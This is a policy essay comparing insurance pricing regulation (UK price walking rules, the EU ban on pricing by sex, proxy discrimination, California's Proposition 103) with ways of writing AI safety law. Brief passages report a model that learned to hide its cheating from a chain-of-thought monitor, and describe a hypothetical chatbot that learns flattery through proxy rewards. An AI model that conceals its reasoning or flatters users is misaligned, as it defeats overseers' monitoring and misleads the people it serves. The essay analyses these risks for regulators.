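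An approved list of AI training methods would slow innovation far more than California's list does. An insurer can sell car insurance for years using the same factors, but an AI developer changes its data and methods with every model, often many times during development, and would need permission for each change. An approved list makes more sense for a small area where mistakes are very dangerous. For instance, a regulator could let developers train on laboratory protocols only from approved sources and leave the rest of the training text unrestricted.

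### A rule on results

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) let insurers use whatever data they liked and regulated their prices instead. In 2020 it reported that many home and car insurers raised prices year after year for existing customers they predicted were unlikely to shop around, a practice the industry calls price walking. Since January 2022, an insurer may not offer a renewing customer a higher price than it would offer the same person as a new customer. If it would quote a new customer £400, it can't charge a renewing customer with the same car, address and record £480. It has to lower the renewal price or raise the new-customer price.

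Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, assessed the rule for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule, though an outside academic reviewed the work. They collected data on about a tenth of the policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers between 2019 and early 2024. Every insurer had to obey the rule, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore grouped policies by insurer, sales channel and type of cover, and calculated how steeply each group's profit margin had risen with every extra year a customer stayed. They then compared price changes in the groups with steep rises and the groups with little or no rise.

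Suppose prices rose after 2022 by £60 in groups that had never practised price walking and by £50 in groups that had practised it heavily. The estimated effect of the rule would be a £10 reduction. Inflation affected both kinds of group, so the comparison removes it. The comparison also removes any effect the rule had on all groups equally, so the estimate could miss part of the benefit or harm.

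The rule reduced price walking. Existing home insurance customers had paid £95.38 more on average than new ones, and this gap fell to £49.17 after the rule. In the motor market, new customers already paid £20.76 more than existing ones, and the gap grew to £109.19. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because long-standing motor customers are much lower risk on average and had been paying almost as much as new customers.

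The rule saved customers less than the FCA had forecast. Chan and colleagues estimate that it lowered motor premiums by £6.63 a policy, or a little over 1 percent, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years this comes to about £1.6 billion, against a forecast of £2.5 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, where the FCA had expected the rule to save customers £1.7 billion.

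People who used to switch insurers every year lost their discounts. During a period of high inflation, the average price for a new motor customer rose from £458 to £569, while the average renewal price rose only from £437 to £460. Evidence on the quality of cover is mixed. Payouts stayed stable and home policies generally had higher limits, but motor customers paid a larger part of each claim themselves.

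Insurers also changed what they sold. The price comparison site Go.Compare found that the number of "essentials" car policies, which are cheaper and cover less, almost tripled after the rule began. Chan and colleagues saw no general loss of features in their sample, but a quarter of the firms in it sold no essentials policies. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, called it strange that the FCA distanced itself from the idea that its rule had sped up the "hollowing out" of cover.

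Insurers may be using some of the new products to evade the rule. It compares prices for the same policy, so an insurer can charge newcomers less by selling them a different one. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An insurer with several brands can price one cheaply to attract customers, raise its price for everybody once the brand has grown, and then attract newcomers with another brand. Or it can rename its existing policy "Silver" and launch a cheaper "Bronze" version for new customers. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how common these practices are, and they note that a cheaper product can also be a genuine response to customers who are short of money. Most of the breaches that FCA supervisors found were pricing errors, and the supervisors saw no sign of deliberate avoidance.

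The price rule was one of four parts of the FCA's package. Another required firms to let customers cancel automatic renewal through the same channels they had used to buy the policy, much as an AI law might require a particular safeguard. A third, the process rule, required firms to maintain internal processes to ensure that their products offered fair value, and a fourth required them to report data. The process rule was cheap to introduce but expensive to maintain. Small firms said that it cost them £586,000 a year on average, compared with £199,000 for the price rule, though only 11 firms supplied cost figures, and those with high costs may have been more likely to answer. The evaluation could not establish whether product quality improved, so there is less evidence that the process rule was worth its cost than there is for the price rule.

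### Five ways to keep a model's reasoning readable

AI regulators have a similar choice, for example over proposals to keep models' reasoning readable, which may impose a monitorability tax. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and dozens of co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor a model through its chain of thought. They recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A legislature could turn this advice into a mandate in at least five ways.

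A law could ban a training technique, such as rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. As in Michigan, such a ban would leave everything else legal. A developer could still reward very short reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read, or build a model that does its intermediate work in numbers instead of words.

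If a rule requires a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning, compliance is easy to check because the monitor is either running or it isn't. But a developer could comply with the rule by running a weak monitor, or by running a good one on text that no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers.

A rule on results could require the developer to catch, say, 95 percent of the misbehaviour that an independent tester provokes. The developer could use longer reasoning, a smaller model, a better monitor or a method nobody has thought of yet, and would have a reason to find the cheapest. This freedom is the main attraction of the FCA's approach. But the FCA's task was easier, because an insurer can calculate both prices for the same customer and compare them. A rule on AI safety results would depend on a test that covers only a sample of what a model might do, and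 that a developer can train for.

Or the law could require each developer to publish a plan for keeping reasoning readable and report how well it worked. This is closest to what Korbak and colleagues proposed. It informs outsiders and has little effect on performance, but a developer that thinks readable reasoning would hurt performance too much can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

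Liability leaves the choice of safety measures to the developer but makes it pay for the harm it causes. This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage, and a $10 million monitor reduces its chance from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The monitor prevents $16 million of expected damage, so a developer that must pay for all the damage should buy it. A developer with only $1 billion in assets would save only $8 million in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the monitor.

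The effect of liability also depends on which defences courts accept. Prince and Schwarcz explain that American employers can be liable for practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent, but have a defence if the practice serves a business need and no less discriminatory alternative exists. Software that uses proxies for group membership will usually qualify for this defence, because the proxies help it predict what the employer wants to know. An AI developer sued for leaving out a safeguard could similarly argue that the safeguard would have made the product worse. If lost performance is a complete defence, liability can't make developers adopt safeguards that reduce performance.

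### What AI laws required in late 2026

As of December 2026, no major AI law requires developers to give up a stated amount of performance or to use a named technique that would reduce it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Mitigating a risk may well make a model weaker, but the Act lets providers choose the method.

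A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories define in advance the level of risk they consider acceptable and commit not to release a model that exceeds it. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering data, training a model to refuse some requests, and monitoring its inputs and outputs. A signatory could therefore have to accept a weaker model or delay a release, but it sets the risk criteria itself, subject to the regulator's scrutiny, and chooses among the safeguards.

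American states have mostly required AI developers to publish their safety processes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies California's wording on frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act requires developers above a compute threshold to publish a report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Chip Dispatch's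 *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

These laws can hold a developer to an alignment tax it has promised to bear. If its framework commits it to a burdensome safeguard, it can't quietly drop the safeguard when a rival releases a faster model. But the same duty gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced some of them to weaken a model or hold it back. The amendment in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with a law centred on transparency and reporting.

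In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A switch that nobody uses reduces performance very little, so requiring one would impose a very small alignment tax. Developers have been less willing to accept a rule on results. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking a model's release if it failed independent safety tests (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

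According to the same article, Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by November 4. Two Senate bills from September 2025 take different approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before release, but would not set a score that the systems must reach. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, relies on liability and would let people sue developers over harm from defective design or inadequate warnings. A developer might then accept an alignment tax to avoid lawsuits, but no official would tell it how much to accept.

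### If a required technique becomes obsolete

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The history of Anthropic's classifiers supports this, since a law that required the first version by name would have locked in its much higher running costs. Michigan's ban on credit scores was already out of date when it passed, because the largest insurers were using something else.

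This is a good argument against putting a technique in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring techniques at all. Legislators can write the intended result into the statute and let an agency keep a list of techniques that count as achieving it. A developer that uses a listed technique knows it complies. A developer that has found a better technique can ask the agency to accept it, with evidence that it protects at least as well. California's car insurance rules have changed in this way without a new vote on Proposition 103. Insurers there priced by gender for more than 30 years, until the insurance commissioner ended the practice by regulation in 2019.

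A rule on results can become obsolete too. Once developers learn to pass a test, or every model becomes good enough to pass it, the test reveals little about the risk. So the agency has to revise its tests as well as its list of techniques, and it needs staff who understand both.

Approval also takes time, during which the developer has to keep using the older safeguard. That wastes some money and performance, but the public stays protected, and a deadline of perhaps 90 days for the agency's decision would limit the waste. For a safeguard against a catastrophic risk, the developer should have to wait for that decision. Letting developers switch whenever they judge the new technique to be as good would give them much the same freedom that Michigan's open-ended exception gave insurers.

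## How banned information returned through other variables

When a law bans a rating factor, an insurer can comply by deleting the factor from its pricing formula and recalculating the rest. But the recalculation can restore part of the deleted information through other variables, even if nobody at the company intends it. The European Union's ban on pricing by sex shows how this happens, and statisticians have since worked out a way to prevent it.

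### How a deleted variable comes back

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data. They generated 3,000 observations with three characteristics, x1, x2 and x3, of which x2 and x3 were correlated. Claims were a weighted sum of the three characteristics plus random noise. They estimated the weights with regression, the standard method, and got 3.04 for x1, 4.04 for x2 and 2.36 for x3. When they removed x3 and ran the regression again, the weight on x2 rose to 5.24 and the weight on x1 barely changed.

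The size of the increase follows from a simple formula:

new weight on x2 = old weight on x2 + (old weight on x3 × δ)

δ is the average rise in x3 when x2 rises by one and x1 stays the same. In this simulation δ is about 0.51, so the increase is 2.36 × 0.51, or 1.20. Customers with a high x2 tend to have a high x3, and they pay more for it under the new formula. If the two characteristics were unrelated, δ would be zero and x3 would no longer affect prices. The substitute was imperfect, since the new formula explained 79.7 percent of the variation in claims, down from 86.7 percent.

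The same thing happens with real rating factors. *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), by the economics consultancy Oxera for the Association of British Insurers, gives an example using sex and engine size. Women pay £1,000 to insure a 1-litre car and £2,000 to insure a 3-litre car. Men pay £1,500 and £3,000, so the larger car costs twice as much to insure for either sex. Women drive 70 percent of the insurer's 1-litre cars and 30 percent of its 3-litre cars.

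Without sex in the formula, the insurer needs one price for each engine size that covers the claims on those cars:

1-litre: (0.7 × £1,000) + (0.3 × £1,500) = £1,150

3-litre: (0.3 × £2,000) + (0.7 × £3,000) = £2,700

The larger car now costs 2.35 times as much to insure, although large engines have not become any riskier. If women also made up 70 percent of the drivers of 3-litre cars, insuring one would cost £2,300. Insurers charge the other £400 because the drivers of these cars are more likely to be men.

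The more strongly engine size correlates with sex, the more of the banned information it restores. If women drove 99 percent of the 1-litre cars and men drove 99 percent of the 3-litre ones, the prices would be £1,005 and £2,990. Nearly everyone would pay about what they paid before the ban.

A variable can affect prices even when it does not itself affect risk. Oxera imagines an insurer whose customers all drive 1-litre cars, some red and some blue. Men drive 80 percent of the red cars and women 80 percent of the blue. Colour has no effect on accidents, but an insurer that priced by colour after the ban would charge £1,400 for a red car and £1,100 for a blue one.

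Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) explain in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* that a proxy effect arises only if the permitted variable carries information about the banned trait and expected claims differ by that trait among customers who are otherwise alike. If men and women with the same car, age and record cost the same to insure, guessing a customer's sex doesn't help the insurer predict claims.

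### The European ban on pricing by sex

A 2004 EU directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different prices, but it let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception along with two men, Mr van Vugt and Mr Basselier. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, both men paid more for life insurance than women of the same age.

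Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 1 March 2011 that the exception was invalid. The court reasoned that the exception risked letting insurers discriminate by sex indefinitely, contrary to the principle of equal treatment (Gil-Bazo, 2016, *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*). Insurers had until 21 December 2012 to stop using sex to set prices.

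The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling then allowed insurers to keep using variables correlated with sex if these were "true risk factors in their own right". As Aseervatham and colleagues point out, the guidelines included no calculation for checking this. In Oxera's example, the phrase rules out car colour but doesn't limit how much weight an insurer may give to engine size. Because engine size does predict claims, an insurer that charges 2.35 times as much for the larger car appears to comply, even though the engine's true effect is a factor of 2.

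Aseervatham and colleagues estimated how much this would matter at one German car insurer. They used the prices of 36,362 liability policies from 2011, when the company could still price by sex, and reconstructed its pricing formula from its data on each customer. Women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than men with similar cars, mileage and claims records. Between the ages of 26 and 65, the difference never exceeded about €10. Women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more than comparable men.

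Deleting sex from the formula reduced its adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in premiums that it explains, only from 0.748 to 0.742. Aseervatham and colleagues take this as a sign that other variables easily captured part of the effect of sex. This is weak evidence, because sex made little difference to most customers' premiums. Only 2.4 percent of the men and 7.3 percent of the women were aged 21 to 25, so overall accuracy would have fallen very little even if no other variable had acted as a proxy for sex.

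In their other, more informative comparison, they calculated a second set of prices that removed both sex and its proxy effects, using a method explained below. For middle-aged drivers, these prices were almost the same as those from simple deletion. They differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, who would pay less after simple deletion than under truly neutral prices. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars had an average engine power of 78 kilowatts and women's had 59, so the car was quite a good indicator of the driver's sex.

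An insurer could also strengthen the proxies without collecting new data. Aseervatham and colleagues let the effects of engine power, mileage, the car's age and the length of ownership vary with the driver's age. This formula explained 0.750 of the variation without using sex, slightly more than the simpler formula had explained with it. Some of that gain is unrelated to sex, since the same change also improved the formula that included it. Still, the result shows how easily a company could recover the lost accuracy through routine work on its formula. The study used only prices from before the ban, so it does not show what this insurer did afterwards.

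### Forecasts and what followed

British insurers warned that the ban would be expensive for young women. Oxera's modelling, based on 2008 data from several large insurers, predicted that average premiums would rise by almost 25 percent for women under 25 and fall by 10 percent for men of the same age. Girl Motor, a broker for women drivers, predicted a 30 percent rise for young women, according to Insurance Times' *Rulings on age discrimination could be next, warns Girl Motor director*.

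Oxera also expected insurers to add a safety margin at first. In one of its examples, the average cost of insuring 20-year-old drivers is £1,600, but young men cost £2,000. An insurer that doesn't know how many young men its new price will attract might charge everybody close to £2,000 until it finds out.

The early figures were milder. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* cites an index from the Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, in which premiums for women aged 17 to 22 rose by about 12 percent while those for men of that age stayed roughly the same. A study by the comparison site GoCompare, cited by Gil-Bazo, looked at 7 million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013 and found that premiums rose by £9 for women aged 17 to 20 but fell by £59 for women overall.

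Car insurance was getting cheaper for other reasons at the time, so a fall in women's premiums doesn't show that the ban helped them. Comparing young women with young men removes the general trend. Oxera's forecast implied that young women's premiums would rise by 39 percent relative to young men's (1.25 / 0.90 ≈ 1.39), while the AA's figures imply a rise of about 12 percent. This comparison is rough because the age groups differ, but the gap is large.

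The insurers' forecast may have been too high, which would partly explain the difference. Proxies may also have reduced the increase for young women. But Oxera's model already let the existing variables absorb part of the effect of sex, so proxies would explain the difference only if insurers relied on them more than the model assumed, for example by giving more weight to a variable that the model had treated as minor.

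Occupation was an obvious possible proxy for sex. The economist Stephen McDonald, of Newcastle University, compared quotes for people in different jobs before and after the ban. Among young drivers, quotes for jobs done mostly by women had become cheaper relative to quotes for jobs done mostly by men. The ban would have given insurers no reason to make that change if they valued occupation only for what it reveals about driving. The effect also appeared at the ages where sex had mattered most in the German data.

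Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, had defended the use of occupation soon after the ban, arguing in the Actuarial Post article that a person's job reveals something about their driving habits and lifestyle. It cited a 2011 survey in which pilots of harbour ships, who are mostly men, got lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. Owners of mobile discos paid the most, and Fitch suggested that they often drive late at night, when fatal accidents are more common.

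This is good evidence that occupation predicts claims in its own right. But it is weak evidence about proxies, because insurers in 2011 could still use sex directly and didn't need a substitute. Fitch and McDonald could both be right, since occupation may be a true risk factor that insurers weighted more heavily after the ban, like engine size in Oxera's example.

Average premiums also can't show whether insurers were evading the ban, because men and women don't buy the same cover for the same cars. In the German data, men's cars were more powerful and men drove further. Immediately after the ban, men paid £27 a year more than women on average, according to Confused.com figures in Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. The gap later widened, but it would widen without any proxy effect if powerful cars became more expensive to repair.

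Comparing quotes for a man and a woman who give identical answers misses any evasion through other variables. An insurer that has deleted sex will always quote them the same price, however much weight it puts on engine size or occupation. The average gap between men's and women's prices has the opposite weakness, because it overstates evasion.

### Evasion or better measurement

Some substitutes are better rating factors than a driver's sex. A "black box" in the car can record speed, braking and driving style, so an insurer no longer has to guess how carefully somebody drives. After the ban, a new British company called Drive Like a Girl offered cover to men and women who agreed to have one fitted. Ledger Insights notes that the company's website said the name referred to a safer, smoother driving style.

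If women drive more carefully on average, they will pay less on average under such a scheme. But a careful young man will also pay less, and a reckless young woman will pay more. The ban was meant to stop insurers from charging people for the average behaviour of their sex, and tracking each person's driving serves that purpose. It also lets the insurer recover some of its lost accuracy without evading the ban.

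Prince and Schwarcz describe a test for whether a variable predicts claims in its own right or only stands in for the banned trait. The banned trait is put back into the formula to see whether the suspect variable still predicts claims. Hard braking should still predict them, because drivers who brake hard have more accidents among both women and men. Car colour in Oxera's example would lose its predictive power. Engine size and occupation would keep some of theirs, so the question is how much weight they deserve.

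Better measurement can still have drawbacks. Oxera warned in 2010 that substitutes for sex in insurance pricing might be more expensive or more intrusive. A driver who objects to a tracker in the car may reasonably feel worse off than when the insurer only asked their sex. A regulator that welcomes such a substitute should check what other data it collects.

### How to average out the banned variable

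In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to keep a variable that is correlated with a banned one without letting it act as a proxy. The method first fits the prediction formula with the banned variable included, so that every other variable is weighted only for its own predictive value. It then replaces each person's value for the banned variable with the same average. They illustrated the method with data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed workers are likely to need help finding a job.

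In Oxera's example, the first step gives the four original prices. Half of the insurer's customers are women, so the second step weights the women's and men's prices equally for each engine size. This gives £1,250 for a 1-litre engine, halfway between £1,000 and £1,500, and £2,500 for a 3-litre engine, halfway between £2,000 and £3,000. The table compares the results, assuming 100 women and 100 men.

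| Method | 1-litre car | 3-litre car | Average for women | Average for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices by sex | £1,000 or £1,500 | £2,000 or £3,000 | £1,300 | £2,550 | £1,250 |
| Sex deleted | £1,150 | £2,700 | £1,615 | £2,235 | £620 |
| Sex averaged out | £1,250 | £2,500 | £1,625 | £2,125 | £500 |

Averaging restores the true ratio of 2 between the large and small cars. The new prices bring in £375,000, slightly less than the £385,000 cost of claims. Raising both prices by 2.7 percent, to £1,283 and £2,567, covers the difference and keeps the ratio at 2.

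Men still pay about £500 more than women on average after this correction, because more of them drive 3-litre cars. The gap after simple deletion is £620, so the proxy effect accounts for about £120 of it, less than a fifth, and a regulator who treated the whole gap as evasion would be wrong about most of it.

The proxy effect grows with the correlation between sex and the other variable. In a second simulation, Aseervatham and colleagues deleted the sex variable and measured how much remained of the price gap that sex had directly caused. None remained when the correlation was zero, and about 30 percent remained when it was 0.6. In the engine example, 16 percent remains (£120 out of £750).

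A group of actuarial researchers later gave the method a general form. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, define three prices for a customer with permitted characteristics x:

- The best-estimate price, μ(x, d), is the expected claims of a customer who also has the banned trait d.
- The unawareness price is the sum over all values of d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x), where P(d | x) is the share of customers with characteristics x who have trait d. Simple deletion produces this price.
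- The discrimination-free price is the sum of μ(x, d) × P*(d), where P*(d) is a fixed share that is the same for every customer.

The last two formulas differ only in their weights. In Oxera's example, P(woman | x) is 0.7 for a 1-litre car, because the insurer in effect uses the car to guess the driver's sex, while P*(woman) is 0.5 for every car. The method works with any pricing model, including a neural network, and nobody has to identify the proxies first.

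Average prices can still differ between ethnic groups under the "discrimination-free" formula. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, applied it to 165,511 policy-years of data from a large motor insurer, dating from around the turn of the century. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance but didn't use it for pricing. With ethnicity in the formula, differences between ethnic groups accounted for 8.9 percent of the variation in prices. Deleting ethnicity reduced this to 6.4 percent, and averaging it out reduced it to 5.3 percent. The differences that remained after averaging came from legitimate factors that varied between the groups.

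Proxy effects accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in prices in this portfolio. But they were much larger for drivers aged around 20 in one ethnic group, whose members made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups. Abootalebi and colleagues also found weak but systematic proxy effects for sex in two other sets of insurance data. As in Germany, a small average effect across the portfolio can hide a small group that pays noticeably more or less than it should.

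Some variables in the 2026 study reduced proxy effects, so a regulator who bans a variable only because it correlates with ethnicity could make the remaining proxies stronger. This is another reason to judge the whole formula and its results before banning more variables.

### Why insurers prefer simple deletion

Insurers have little reason to use the averaging method unless they must, because simple deletion keeps some information about the banned trait and so predicts claims better. German law prohibited only the direct use of sex, so Aseervatham and colleagues expected insurers there to choose deletion for its better predictions.

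Competition pushes in the same direction. Suppose one insurer does more than the law requires by averaging out the effect of sex, and charges £1,283 for a 1-litre car and £2,567 for a 3-litre one. A rival that only deletes the sex variable can offer the small car at £1,150 and still cover its claims. The first insurer loses its 1-litre customers and keeps the 3-litre ones, who cost £2,700 each, so it loses £133 on every policy it has left.

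A rule requiring all insurers to average would stop this undercutting, but insurers would still earn £133 on each small car and lose £133 on each large one, so they would have a reason to advertise to people with small cars. Oxera concluded that neutral prices would be unsustainable without payments from one group of policies to the other, and thought neutral pricing would often be very costly, if not impossible. It was writing for the insurers' trade association, but the arithmetic of its example is sound.

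The method also needs the banned data. An insurer can't average out sex if it doesn't know which customers are women. A law against using a trait makes companies reluctant to record it, and many people would hesitate to tell an insurer their ethnicity even if it promised not to use the answer against them. An expert quoted in Insurance Times said that collecting such data "raises privacy concerns". But without the data, neither a company nor its regulator can check the company's prices for discrimination. Mahony notes in *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers* that British insurers often ask customers their sex but generally don't collect data on their ethnicity.

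An insurer may need to know the trait for only some of its customers. The neural network in the 2022 paper by Lindholm and colleagues is trained both to predict claims for each value of the banned trait and to estimate the trait where it is missing. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's trait was known. When the trait was missing for many customers, it did far better than a network that used only the customers whose trait was known. A regulator could require insurers to ask a sample of volunteers about the trait and to use their answers only for removing proxy effects. The researchers have not shown that people who volunteer this information resemble those who refuse, so a real scheme would have to check.

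Not every ban needs the full method. Aseervatham and colleagues had too little claims data to build an insurer's pricing formula from scratch, so they reconstructed it from the insurer's prices alone. They suggest that a regulator could run the same comparison and prescribe a method only if the proxy effects matter. This would take little work, but it assumes that the old prices reflected real risks, which their claims data were too sparse to confirm.

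### Proxies that nobody chose

In the cases above, a person could see from the pricing formula which variable had replaced the banned one. Machine learning makes this harder. Prince and Schwarcz, who base their case for approved lists on this problem, argue that human decision-makers seldom use proxies by accident, and that checking the obvious ones, such as postal codes, usually prevents it. They consider unintentional proxies "virtually inevitable" with machine learning unless permitted variables capture the same predictive information more directly.

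The company may not know this is happening. Its staff may lack the skill to understand the model, or the model may be too complicated even for experts. They may also know which variable raises a price but not why it predicts claims. In each case, the company's managers could truthfully tell a regulator that they never meant to use the banned information.

Pricing on a variable can harm a group even if the variable isn't a proxy for belonging to that group. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, a life insurer charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for cancer-related gene variants. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the insurer could include genetic risk in its model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genes. Including race would probably not have that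 effect. The insurer would therefore be getting round a ban on genetic information but not a ban on pricing by race, even though many of the people who paid more would be Black.

Prince and Schwarcz argue from how the software works that banned information will inevitably return through other variables, but they don't measure how large the effects are, and an inevitable effect can still be small. The two conditions that Abootalebi and colleagues describe still apply, and the effects measured so far in car insurance are mostly small. They could be much larger where a banned trait strongly predicts risk and the company holds thousands of facts about each person, as with genetic risk and life insurance.

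Unintentional proxies can do the same harm as deliberate ones, so a rule that punishes only intentional evasion will miss many harmful proxies. European law may already go further. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines the argument that some algorithms discriminate directly in the legal sense. A company generally can't justify direct discrimination by showing that it had a good reason. If courts accept this argument for a pricing model, an insurer might not be able to defend the model by proving that a variable predicts claims.

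### What the rule should say about results

The 2004 directive said that the use of sex as a factor must not result in different premiums for individuals. An insurer that deletes sex and puts more weight on engine size can say that the difference results from the engine. A better rule would keep the ban on using sex and add a limit on what the other variables may do:

*No permitted variable may affect the price by more than it affects expected claims among customers of the same sex.*

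In Oxera's example, a 3-litre car costs twice as much to insure as a 1-litre car among both women and men. An insurer that charged 2.35 times as much for the 3-litre car would break this rule, even if unintentionally. Car colour could not affect the price. In-car tracking would be allowed as long as the price reflected the risk shown by each person's driving.

The limit would need some tolerance, because insurers can only estimate these effects. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on permissible proxy power over time, as courts and algorithm developers learn more about what variables can reveal. A regulator might start with a ratio of 2.1 in the engine example and tighten it when the data improve.

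Requiring equal average prices for men and women would be simpler, but it can forbid sound pricing. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes two insurers that use the same variable, which fully explains expected claims but is correlated with a protected trait at only one of them. If prices had to be statistically independent of the trait, that insurer could not use the variable and the other could, although neither gains anything from guessing the trait. Such a requirement would also conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which allow true risk factors.

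An AI mandate that only bans an input has the same gap as the directive. Suppose a law forbids developers to train a chatbot on users' approval ratings, because people rate flattery highly and the chatbot learns to flatter them. A developer deletes the ratings and instead trains the chatbot to make users return the next day. If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, return visits carry much of the same information as the ratings, and the chatbot still learns to flatter, though the developer may not have intended it. The law would work better if it also limited how often the chatbot may agree with false statements in an independent test.

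A rule that requires developers to remove hazardous documents from the training text can fail in the same way, since a model may learn the material from documents that nobody thought to remove. The law should name both the documents that developers must not use and the dangerous ability that the released model must not have.

Averaging does not carry over to this case. An insurer can calculate how much of a price comes from sex and remove exactly that amount, but a developer has no equally precise way to remove one ability from a trained model and can only test whether it is still there. The testers need dangerous questions and correct answers, so somebody has to hold the information that the rule is meant to keep out of the model, just as an insurer has to record its customers' sex in order to remove its effect from their prices.

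## Writing a compliance measure that cannot be met on paper

A law that limits results needs a compliance measure, which is the number or test a regulator uses to decide whether a firm has met the rule. If the measure is badly designed, a firm can sometimes pass it without changing what the law was meant to change. California's car insurers could do this for about ten years under Proposition 103.

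### A ranking with no scale

Proposition 103 ranks its three mandatory factors "in decreasing order of importance": driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Optional factors approved by the insurance commissioner rank below them. Supporters promised voters in 1988 that insurers would have to base prices on driving record first, ahead of where people live.

The law gave no way to measure importance. According to a California appeal court in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), no other state had such a rule, and the "weight" of a rating factor had no established meaning, even among actuaries. The state considered at least seven alternatives before it chose a method.

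Insurers thought the order of their calculations was enough to comply. They estimate relativities, or price multipliers, one factor at a time, and each factor explains only the differences in cost that earlier factors left unexplained. In one example, drivers with up to four years' experience have a relativity of 1.95 before any adjustment. Their driving records and mileage already multiply their price by 1.1, so the relativity for experience falls to 1.95 / 1.1, or 1.77. Analysing driving record first credits it with any effect it shares with later factors. But a factor can come first and still have little influence on the price, as the state's insurance department later pointed out.

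The first commissioner to tackle the problem, Roxani Gillespie, chose a strict rule. The combined weight of all the optional factors had to be less than the weight of driving experience, the lightest of the three mandatory factors. Gillespie expected this to raise premiums outside the cities, so she also capped the increases. In May 1990 a Los Angeles judge blocked the rule as artificial. The department then studied more than 10 million records from the state's 11 largest insurers, and reported in 1994 that none of the insurers complied with the ranking. Two years later another commissioner, Chuck Quackenbush, adopted a milder rule that used an average.

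### How State Farm's plan passed

Under the 1996 rule, an insurer calculated each car's premium twice, with and without the factor in question. The factor's weight was the average difference, ignoring whether the factor raised or lowered the price:

weight = sum of |premium with the factor − premium without it| / number of cars

If driving record adds $75 to one customer's premium and takes $50 and $25 off two others, its weight is (75 + 50 + 25) / 3, or 50. State Farm, the state's largest car insurer, included 2,751,975 cars in its calculation. Driving record raised or lowered their liability premiums by a total of $56,833,135, an average of $20.65 per car, so its weight was 20.65.

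The insurer calculated a separate weight for each mandatory factor but only one for all the optional factors, which was the average of their individual weights. State Farm's approved plan had these weights:

| Factor | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Mandatory | 20.65 |
| Annual mileage | Mandatory | 13.64 |
| Driving experience | Mandatory | 10.51 |
| Territory | Optional | 34.60 |
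| Gender and marital status | Optional | 25.10 |
| Years with the company | Optional | 15.51 |
| One car or several | Optional | 14.52 |
| Academic standing | Optional | 2.70 |
| Share of driving by this driver | Optional | 2.22 |
| Driver education | Optional | 1.51 |
| Use of the car | Optional | 1.46 |
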